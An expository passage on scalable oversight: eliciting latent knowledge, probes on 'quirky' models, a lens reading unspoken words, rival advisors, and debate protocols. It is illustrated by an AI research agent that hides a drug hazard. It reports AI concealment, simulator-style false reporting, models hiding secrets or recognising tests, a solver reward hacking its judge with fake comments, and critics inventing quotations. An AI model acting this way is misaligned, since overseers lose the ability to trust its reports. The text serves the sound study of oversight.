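### How this differs from a disclosure game

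Like the drug company, the people watching the vault know less than the system that advises them, and some of what they don't know may be of a kind they have never thought of.

The reporter's "yes, the diamond is there" is not hard evidence, because people can check it only against the footage, which the tampering corrupts. Skeptical inference from silence is also of little use, because the reporter answers every question.

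People can still be skeptical of the answer itself. Let c be the probability that training produced a direct translator, and assume the translator is always right. If the footage looks fine and the diamond is safe, both reporters say "yes". If the footage looks fine but the diamond is gone, only the simulator says "yes", so the probability of a "yes" is 1 − c. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is therefore 1/(1 − c), which is 2 if c is 0.5 and 10 if c is 0.9. More questions about the diamond won't raise it, because a simulator would answer all of them the way people expect. The company has as little basis for estimating c as it had for estimating h, the chance that its agent would volunteer a damaging fact.

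A "no" is much more informative. The simulator never says the diamond is gone when the footage looks fine, so one such answer that later proves right is strong evidence that the reporter is not simply simulating people. Confirming the answer requires a check that nobody had thought of when the reporter gave it.

The reason for the misleading report also differs. A seller conceals a flaw to sell more, whereas the human simulator gains nothing if someone steals the diamond. It gives false answers because training rewarded answers that people believed. A buyer could deter the seller by paying less when she says nothing or by demanding a warranty, but neither would change a reporter that isn't trying to earn anything. Unlike a buyer, the developer can change the training data, penalize certain kinds of reporter and read the system's internal state.

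Even when the reporter has no preferences, the result can resemble cherry-picking, because the vault system selects plans by how good they look. Suppose 1 plan in 100 protects the diamond, and 1 in 10,000 tampers undetectably with the camera. A random choice among the plans that look fine would tamper about 1% of the time. But a system that searches a million plans will find about 100 that tamper, and if faked footage looks slightly better than real footage, it will choose one of those. If the reporter is a simulator, it will approve the choice.

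An actual research agent might have a seller's reasons to conceal things and also give answers that nobody can check. Christiano and colleagues note that a predictor might itself learn to pursue goals. They treat this as a difficulty separate from ontology identification, though they don't think anyone can draw a sharp line between the two.

### One question can cover unlisted facts

Skeptical inference requires a list of what the advisor could have shown. If someone did manage to train a direct translator, the receiver could do without that list, which no disclosure game allows, and ask "Is the diamond still there?" Because the question is about the outcome, a truthful "no" would cover the fake diamond, the hacked camera and any method of theft that nobody has imagined.

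The company therefore doesn't need to have thought of patients' breath, but its question must be broad enough. If it asks, "Will this compound harm the patients?", the truthful answer is no, because the harm falls on their spouses. If it asks, "Will anyone fall ill who would have stayed well if nobody had taken this compound?", the truthful answer is yes. The company can then reject the compound or ask who will fall ill and how. To ask the broader question, it has to care about people other than its patients, but listing who matters is much easier than listing everything that could hurt them.

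A truthful reporter would also help with the metabolic regime that takes a specialist a year to understand. The company could ask whether any of its patients will be harmed and use the answer without learning the concept.

It is less clear what happens when people lack a word for the harm itself as well as for its cause. The 2021 report discusses such cases in an appendix on what it calls narrow elicitation, which covers questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer. Christiano and colleagues accept that important events may happen that people cannot understand or ask about.

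"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of Bob, whose brain is full of tiny robots that influence what he says. When asked for a random number between 1 and 10, he says "7" because of the robots. The reporter may call this random, since people never had any other explanation for such a choice. When asked for the capital of France, he says "Paris", but only because a machine in his head calculated the answer. The reporter must not say that he learned it in school, because people do use that explanation for such answers, and here it is false.

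In another example, people believe that bad air, or *miasma*, causes influenza, while an AI system knows about viruses. If ten guests catch influenza at a party, the reporter should say that miasma was present, because that is the closest description people have of the cause. If someone poisoned the guests, it should not say this, even though the pattern of illness looks the same. People with a mistaken theory of influenza could therefore still learn that the poisoning was not an ordinary outbreak. When the real cause is too strange to explain, the reporter could say that something beyond human understanding happened, as long as it does not confirm the familiar explanation.

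Suppose the compound damages patients in a way that no human language has a word for, and that they look, feel and behave as they did before. The company could ask, "Do these patients feel well for the same reasons as healthy people?" If the damage changes those reasons, a truthful reporter would have to say no, which would warn the company. But if every explanation people have still holds despite the damage, narrow elicitation will not reveal it.

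Christiano and colleagues think this limit may be acceptable. They argue that if AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can work out later what else matters. This is reasonable for harms that can be dealt with later and don't impair people's judgment, but a drug that millions of people take for decades may cause a harm that must be dealt with now and that impairs their judgment.

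The company might try to get around the limit by asking, "Is there anything that would make us reject this compound if we understood it?" A reliable "no" would certify that the disclosure was complete, which no advisor in a disclosure game can do. But this question falls outside narrow elicitation, because the answer depends on what people would think after learning concepts they do not yet have.

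### Recovering answers that researchers already know

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether researchers can recover what a system knows when its answers are wrong. They trained eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 models. Each one gave correct answers when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and made a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". For example, when the prompt contained "Bob", the models trained on addition accepted sums whose first digit was one too high, such as 21 + 34 = 65.

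The researchers then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether a statement is true. They trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes trained on Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on easy questions scored 0.79, about 75% of the way from 0.53 to 0.87. Without the shift to harder questions, the figure was 89%.

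So these models still represented the right answer internally while giving the wrong one. But a probe trained on Alice's prompts could have learned to track either the truth or what the model was about to say, since the two are the same in those prompts. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the wrong output. Training leaves the same ambiguity between the two reporters in the vault example. In this experiment, the researchers could tell the two kinds of probe apart only because they knew the right answers.

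Mallen and colleagues say such tests aren't practical where human experts fail, because researchers couldn't tell whether a method had worked. They also tried probes that learn without labeled answers, which would suit questions nobody can answer. These probes recovered 54% of the difference when they learned only from easy questions. When they learned from all the questions, as their inventors intended, they recovered 15% or 36%, depending on the method. The researchers still needed correct labels to tell which end of a probe's scale meant "true".

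Mallen and colleagues' most promising result for unfamiliar facts may be a detector that learns what a model's internal activity looks like on Alice's easy questions and flags anything unusual, without trying to find the right answer. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of up to 0.95, without seeing any labeled examples of Bob's behavior. In principle, it could warn the company about a problem that nobody has a concept for. But a research agent that does something new and harmless would also look unusual, and Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that it could be hard to choose how unusual a case must be to count as suspicious.

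More recent experiments have tried to make models reveal things they hide. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge, such as the user's gender, but deny having it when asked. A second language model acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret using various techniques. Techniques that read the model's internal state helped, but the most effective one needed no such access. It supplied the opening words of the model's reply and let the model complete it, and the completion revealed the secret.

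This technique might well work on an agent that had noticed the breath hazard and learned not to mention it, but the experiment does not show that it would work on a fact the auditor cannot describe. The researchers could score each guess because they had planted each secret. An auditor that received a description of the metabolic regime could not tell whether it was the agent's real secret or nonsense.

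*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a different way to train models to answer honestly. The developer trains a model on evaluators of varying quality, rather than just one, and tells it which kind it faces. In deployment, the developer asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator, better than any in the training data. The method assumes that the model has learned how the rewarded answers change as evaluators improve and can extend that pattern. But the extended pattern could produce answers suited to an evaluator who knows the truth, or to one who only applies the same concepts more carefully. Both fit the training data, so the theorem of Friedl and colleagues seems to apply unless the method gives training some reason to favor answers suited to the evaluator who knows the truth.

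### Reading words that a model does not say

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduces the *Jacobian lens*, a way of reading a model's unspoken thoughts. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens estimates how strongly the model's current internal state disposes it to say that word now or later. It averages this effect over a thousand different texts to capture a general readiness to say a word, not the word's role in one sentence. It then produces a ranked list of words for each step of the calculation. The paper calls the part of the internal state that the lens can read a workspace. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this workspace to the thoughts a person can describe, as opposed to the brain's unnoticed work of controlling posture and breathing.

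The words on these lists often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted. The lens also showed a model noticing a bug in code it had only been asked to read, and identifying a protein's function from its raw sequence. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens picked up "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests, it showed words like "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognized the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these internal signals, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies it had not shown before.

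When an agent is unforthcoming, the lens has an advantage over asking questions because the company doesn't need to think of a question. Suppose the agent writes a favorable report on the compound while the lens shows "breath", "wife" and "poison". The company, which had never thought of a breath hazard, can now ask the agent about it or test patients' breath itself. The lens could reveal this hazard because it needs only ordinary words, even though nobody at the company had put them together.

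A missing word, however, shows little, because most of a model's internal features lie outside the part the lens reads. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the lens's output is mostly noise. The basic lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token (a word or part of a word), although the researchers describe extensions to longer phrases. They say the lens captures the model's workspace only approximately and incompletely.

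These limits matter most for concepts that people do not have. The protein example comes closest, because most readers could not tell what a protein does from its sequence. But a biologist can understand the answer, and researchers can check it against the protein's known function. No vocabulary has a word for the agent's metabolic regime, so the lens could at most show ordinary words the agent associates with it, perhaps "unstable" or "threshold". The company would have to understand the regime before it could judge whether those words described it well.

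## Using advisors with opposed interests

Training a reporter or reading an agent's internal state requires access the company may not have, and nobody has shown that either method reveals a fact people cannot describe. The company can instead do what courts do and hear a second advisor who gains if the first one's case fails. If the second advisor has thought of patients' breath and has a reason to bring it up, the company does not need to have thought of it.

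### Two advisors and one hidden fact

Suppose the research agent has found the breath hazard, and a second agent, the rival, has the same records. The research agent earns a reward if the company approves the compound, and the rival earns one if the company rejects it. The company has never thought of the hazard and draws no conclusions from silence, but it can understand and test any finding it receives.

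If neither advisor mentions the hazard, the company approves the compound. When the hazard exists, the rival does better by showing the breath samples, so it does, and the company rejects the compound. When there is no hazard, the rival has no evidence to show and cannot fake any, so the company approves.

Suppose there is another hidden fact, that the by-product does not form if patients take the tablet with food. Without a rival, the agent would never have mentioned this, because it would have had to explain the hazard first. Once the rival has disclosed the hazard, the agent gains by mentioning the effect of food, and the company can approve the compound with an instruction on the label.

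The same reasoning works for any number of facts. Either advisor can show everything, and the company will then make a fully informed decision. If some other decision is better for one advisor, it is worse for the other, who will show everything to prevent it. The company does not need to know what might be missing or which advisor wants what.

Milgrom and Roberts found that opposed interests can in this way make up for some or all of what the receiver lacks. Their result also covers a receiver who wants what is best for the advisors themselves, as an arbitrator might. The right decision then gives the parties the largest total benefit, so any decision with a smaller total leaves at least one of them worse off, and that party has a reason to reveal the missing information.

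Competition alone does not have this effect. Suppose two agents propose different compounds, the company can approve both, and each agent earns a reward for its own. Neither loses anything when the other's compound is approved, so neither has a reason to expose its flaws. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that, outside the two favorable cases, competition works only if the receiver is also skeptical.

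### When advisors can prove only part of what they know

The rival above could prove the hazard outright. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) studies several self-interested advisors who speak in turn and can prove only some of their claims. Lipman and Seppi look for rules that lead the receiver to the full truth even if the receiver knows very little about the advisors' preferences or strategies. If the receiver knows only that the advisors disagree about what it should do, such rules work even when the advisors can prove surprisingly little.

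For example, suppose again that a compound's quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4. One advisor wants the company's estimate to be high and the other wants it to be low. Neither can prove the true quality, but either can disprove any false number. The company believes the latest claim until an advisor disproves it, and then believes the number that advisor offers instead. Suppose the true quality is 2.

1. The first advisor claims 4.
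2. The second disproves 4 and claims 1.
3. The first disproves 1 and claims 3.
4. The second disproves 3, which leaves only 2.

Nobody can disprove 2, so the company ends up with the truth. Whenever the current number is false, one of the advisors prefers the truth and can disprove that number. The company does not need to know which advisor leans which way. If it had only one advisor, whose leaning it did not know, that advisor could keep silent and leave the company's estimate at 2.5. But the advisors need enough time to reply. If the exchange had stopped after the second step, the company would have believed that the quality was 1.

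The company in this example knows that the quality is one of four numbers. Lipman and Seppi's receiver may not know what the speakers want or how they behave, but that is different from not knowing that a kind of hazard exists. Still, a rival can disprove a broad claim even if the company hasn't listed the ways it could be false. If the agent claims that the compound will make nobody ill, one patient's wife with the by-product in her blood is enough to refute it.

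### Voters who have not thought of an issue

Schipper and Woo (2019), in *Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning*, model voters who are unaware of some political issues and unsure where the candidates stand. A candidate's message raises some issues and gives some information about her position on them. She may be vague or leave issues out, but she may not lie. Each voter chooses the candidate he expects to be closest to him, counting only the issues raised in the campaign.

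When candidates can microtarget, sending different messages to different voters, the result is the same as if every voter were aware of every issue and knew every position. Schipper and Woo show by examples that this equivalence may fail without competition or microtargeting, or when voters are limited in their political reasoning.

A hypothetical election illustrates all three conditions. Half of the voters would support a new canal and half would oppose it, but none of them has thought about it. Ann, one candidate, favors the canal, and Bob, the other, opposes it. If they can only address the whole country, either would win one half of the voters and lose the other by raising the subject, so both may keep quiet. If they can write to voters separately, Ann tells the natural supporters about the canal, and Bob tells the natural opponents about it and about his own position.

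Once the opponents learn about the canal from Bob, they can infer from Ann's silence that she supports it, since she would have written to them if she were against it. If they cannot reason this way, Bob can tell them where Ann stands. Schipper and Woo find that such negative campaigning restores their result when voters' reasoning is limited. In presidential elections, it does so even if candidates can send only public messages, but in parliamentary elections the result still requires microtargeting.

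When the receiver is merely uncertain, competition between advisors is unnecessary wherever the single-seller theorem applies. When the receiver is unaware of some possibilities, competition is essential for the ideas that a lone advisor would rather leave out, but not for every new idea. The H\* seller in the earlier certificate game raised a new idea without any rival because it helped her. Examples in which the result fails without competition do not show that it always fails without competition.

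A rival can also send targeted messages to exactly the people whom the first advisor left out, whereas the single firm in Li, Peitz and Zhao's product-safety model used them to keep unaware customers unaware. For the drug company, this means letting the rival report directly to the board and present evidence about the agent's compound as well as its own.

However, better-informed voters may not get better policies. In *Electoral Competition with Strategic Disclosure*, Bizzotto and Solow (2019) let candidates choose their platforms. They find that candidates who can microtarget are more likely to commit to projects that benefit small groups, even when the cost to society exceeds the benefit, and that negative advertising does not prevent this.

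### What a rival has to know, want and explain

A rival protects the company against a fact it has not imagined only if three conditions hold:

- The rival knows the fact.
- It gains by raising the fact.
- It can make the company grasp the fact in time.

The kinds of rival a company might hire do not meet them equally well.

| Second advisor | Does it know the fact? | Does it gain by raising it? | Can it explain the fact in time? |
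|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent | Probably, if it has the same records, unless the agent missed the fact too | Only if its reward outweighs any leaning the copies share | About as well as the agent could |
| A model from another developer | Perhaps, if it can see the records or run its own tests | More likely, since its training was different | Depends on the model |
| An advisor who also profits from silence | Often | No | Does not matter |

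A copy of the agent would find much the same things in the same data, so it is well placed to expose what the agent is hiding but will probably overlook what the agent overlooked. Its training may also have given it the preference that led the agent to keep quiet. The company can reward the copy for finding faults, but this works only if the copy cares more about that reward than about any aim it shares with the agent.

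Suppose, as before, that one compound in five has a reversing fact, that approving such a compound loses 10, and that approving a good one gains 1. Suppose also that the agent never volunteers reversing facts. A copy of the agent that knows 80% of these facts and always raises them gives the company an average gain of 0.4 per compound. If there is an even chance that the copy has the same reason for silence as the agent, it raises only 40% on average, and the company loses 0.4 per compound. Two outside models that each find and raise 40%, independently of each other, together raise 64%, and the company gains 0.08. So two weaker advisors can be better than one strong one if their failures are unrelated. This advantage shrinks if the outside models learned from much the same data and have the same blind spots.

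Advisors from independent developers do not necessarily have opposed interests. Suppose two firms each sell a compound, and the company plans to buy one of them. If only one compound causes the breath hazard, the firm selling the other gains by saying so. If both cause it, raising the hazard may mean that neither firm makes a sale. In that case, the company would need an advisor who gains when it buys neither compound.

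Adding advisors with the same leaning can even hurt. Thordal-Le Quement models a receiver who pays to consult experts one after another and cannot check what they say. Some experts are unbiased, and the others all want to push the receiver's action as high as possible. A biased expert imitates an unbiased one to discourage the receiver from seeking further opinions. The receiver can end up worse off when experts are more numerous, more trustworthy, or cheaper to consult.

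The breath hazard easily meets the condition on explaining, since the company can understand it in a minute and test for it, but the metabolic regime, which takes a specialist a year to learn, does not. If the rival claims that the compound pushes patients out of the safe regime and the agent denies it, the company can check neither claim and has to fall back on its rule for unresolved disputes. If the rule is to reject the compound, the rival can defeat any compound by inventing an objection nobody has time to examine. If the rule is to approve it, the agent can win by keeping the dispute too obscure to resolve. The rival can help only if it finds a consequence of the regime that the company can observe, such as a change in patients' temperature within a week.

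### Debate as a training method

AI researchers have turned the idea of opposed advisors into a training method called *debate*. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. Two powerful AI systems claim different answers to a question and argue in front of a weaker judge, and training rewards the system that the judge decides is right. If true claims are easier to defend than false ones, the systems should learn to tell the truth. Debate thus addresses the same problem as eliciting latent knowledge.

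The debaters narrow the dispute until the judge can settle it. In the company's case, one system might claim that the compound will not make anyone ill. The other replies that it will make patients' spouses ill. The first denies that patients exhale anything harmful, and the second points to a stored breath sample. The company then only has to run one assay, although it could not have evaluated the whole research program and had never thought of the hazard.

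Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with little time can decide any problem a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer took, if the debaters have unlimited computing power. The main weakness of debate is that a debater can make a flawed argument too complex for its opponent to find the flaw during the debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules meant to reduce this problem. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, and does not have to find the false one. The prover picks a smaller claim and labels its probability too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches one a person can judge. The prover earns a reward only if it is right about the direction of the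 estimator's error. The possible rewards grow each round, so the rounds closest to the human judgment count most.

Suppose a prover divides a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which one. The estimator can give each part a 10% chance of being false. The prover gains nothing by disputing any of these estimates, because it does not know which part is false. It also has not made the whole claim look probable, since the estimator is still sure that one part is false.

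Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. An honest prover can win against any estimator if it can divide its claim into parts that it knows how to answer and the division is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts have only a small effect on the conclusion. More exactly, if the chance of error in each part is at most ε, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. An honest estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's wins on average against a dishonest prover, even if the division is not stable. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

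Suppose a claim is true if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the supporting studies to reverse the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, overturning any one of the 50 reverses the conclusion, so ρ is 50.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol and strengthens its guarantees. The first debater divides its claim into parts and says which are true. The second either shows that the division is too sensitive to single errors, which wins the debate, or picks a part to dispute. In the example with two thirds of the studies, a debater lying about the majority must be lying about at least a sixth of all studies. An opponent who picks at random among the supposedly supporting studies therefore catches a lie at least a quarter of the time.

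If the same thing happens at four successive levels, with 99 parts in each division, one debate has at least a 1 in 256 chance of finding a flaw. A thousand debates would have a 98% chance of finding it, whereas checking every part would mean looking at about 96 million. In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does, and the guarantee holds for each question rather than on average. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgments only as answers to questions.

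### Where an unimagined fact can still slip through

Even with these guarantees, the company needs to know what matters. In both protocols, the parties start with a rule for how the truth of a claim depends on the truth of its parts, and the theorems assume that the rule is right. A company that has never thought of the breath hazard might accept the rule that a compound is safe if it does not harm the liver, the kidneys or the heart. The agent could then defend all three parts honestly and win, even though the compound is dangerous. The rival can prevent this only if the company lets it challenge the rule.

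Stability is also hard to achieve when one fact can overturn the conclusion. Suppose a compound is safe only if each of 1,000 possible hazards is absent. Any one of them would reverse the conclusion, so ρ is 1,000. An honest agent with a safe compound would have trouble winning with that argument, because both protocols treat arguments this sensitive as unreliable. It would need evidence that does not depend on every item in a list, such as years of health records for patients and their households. The protocols err on the side of rejecting claims, which protects the company from bad compounds but makes it miss some good ones, as general suspicion did.

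Finally, the theorems assume that people judge the last, smallest claims correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that the formal work on debate treats human judgments as defining what is correct, although a person may make a mistake when checking a claim.

Debate also needs one of the two systems to argue for the truth. Guan and colleagues object that people most need oversight when they cannot trust any system, and they propose a method that uses only one. The checker saves a copy of the system's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state and asks another. The system does not remember the first question, so it cannot adjust its second answer to fit. In one experiment, the checker needed a median of about 76 queries to verify calculations that contained up to 67 million. The method fails if the system can keep notes somewhere that the checker does not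 reset. It also works only for conclusions that hold even if a small share of the answers are wrong, so it would not suit a conclusion that a single hidden hazard reverses.

### What judges do with two advisors

Experiments on debate usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears a single advisor argue for one answer, right or wrong. This is close to the company's original position. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), earlier studies found judges less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were people, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that, in one experiment, judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result.

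Debate has helped most when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the advantage weakens when the judge can also read the text, which suggests that some of the gain comes from revealing evidence rather than reasoning about it better. This fits disclosure theory, in which a rival is useful because it reveals what the first advisor left out.

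*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test with people, with 507 participants across five experiments on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange, and chose again. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words.

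| What the judges read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A single advisor | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, followed by weighted voting among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate are statistically significant, but after reading two advisors, the judges in the first row were only slightly more accurate than guessing, which would be right half the time. By design, about half of the participants began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. When the researchers asked about a related topic afterwards, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

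AI judges benefited less. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. In panels of identical AI judges, minorities with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected theirs. Diverse panels showed the reverse, which is another reason for the company not to rely on copies, even as judges.

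Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped an AI judge in three of five pairings of models. On coding and logic problems, it raised a combined score for recognizing right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the other two pairings, the judge checked much less after hearing from a critic and treated the objection as one more opinion. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a company would be wise to test any new hazard its rival mentions instead of weighing one agent's word against the other's. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, so long exchanges may not be worthwhile when the judge can check the answer.

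These experiments used finished models, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model by debate on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments made to look like the judge's own. These appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The larger benefit was that accuracy did not collapse as training continued.

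Kenton and colleagues used the same model as both solver and critic. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded them for convincing the judge that the solver was wrong, and they learned to attack correct solutions too. This suggests that a reward can be enough to turn copies of a model into opponents, at least when they have no strong aim in common. Training also overrode instructions that told some solvers to give wrong answers, but the researchers call this a relatively mild test and did not try models that had learned a hidden aim.

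With a weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. They limited critiques to 50 to 150 words, and acknowledge that this can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. A rival could describe the breath hazard within such a limit, but could not teach the company the metabolic regime.
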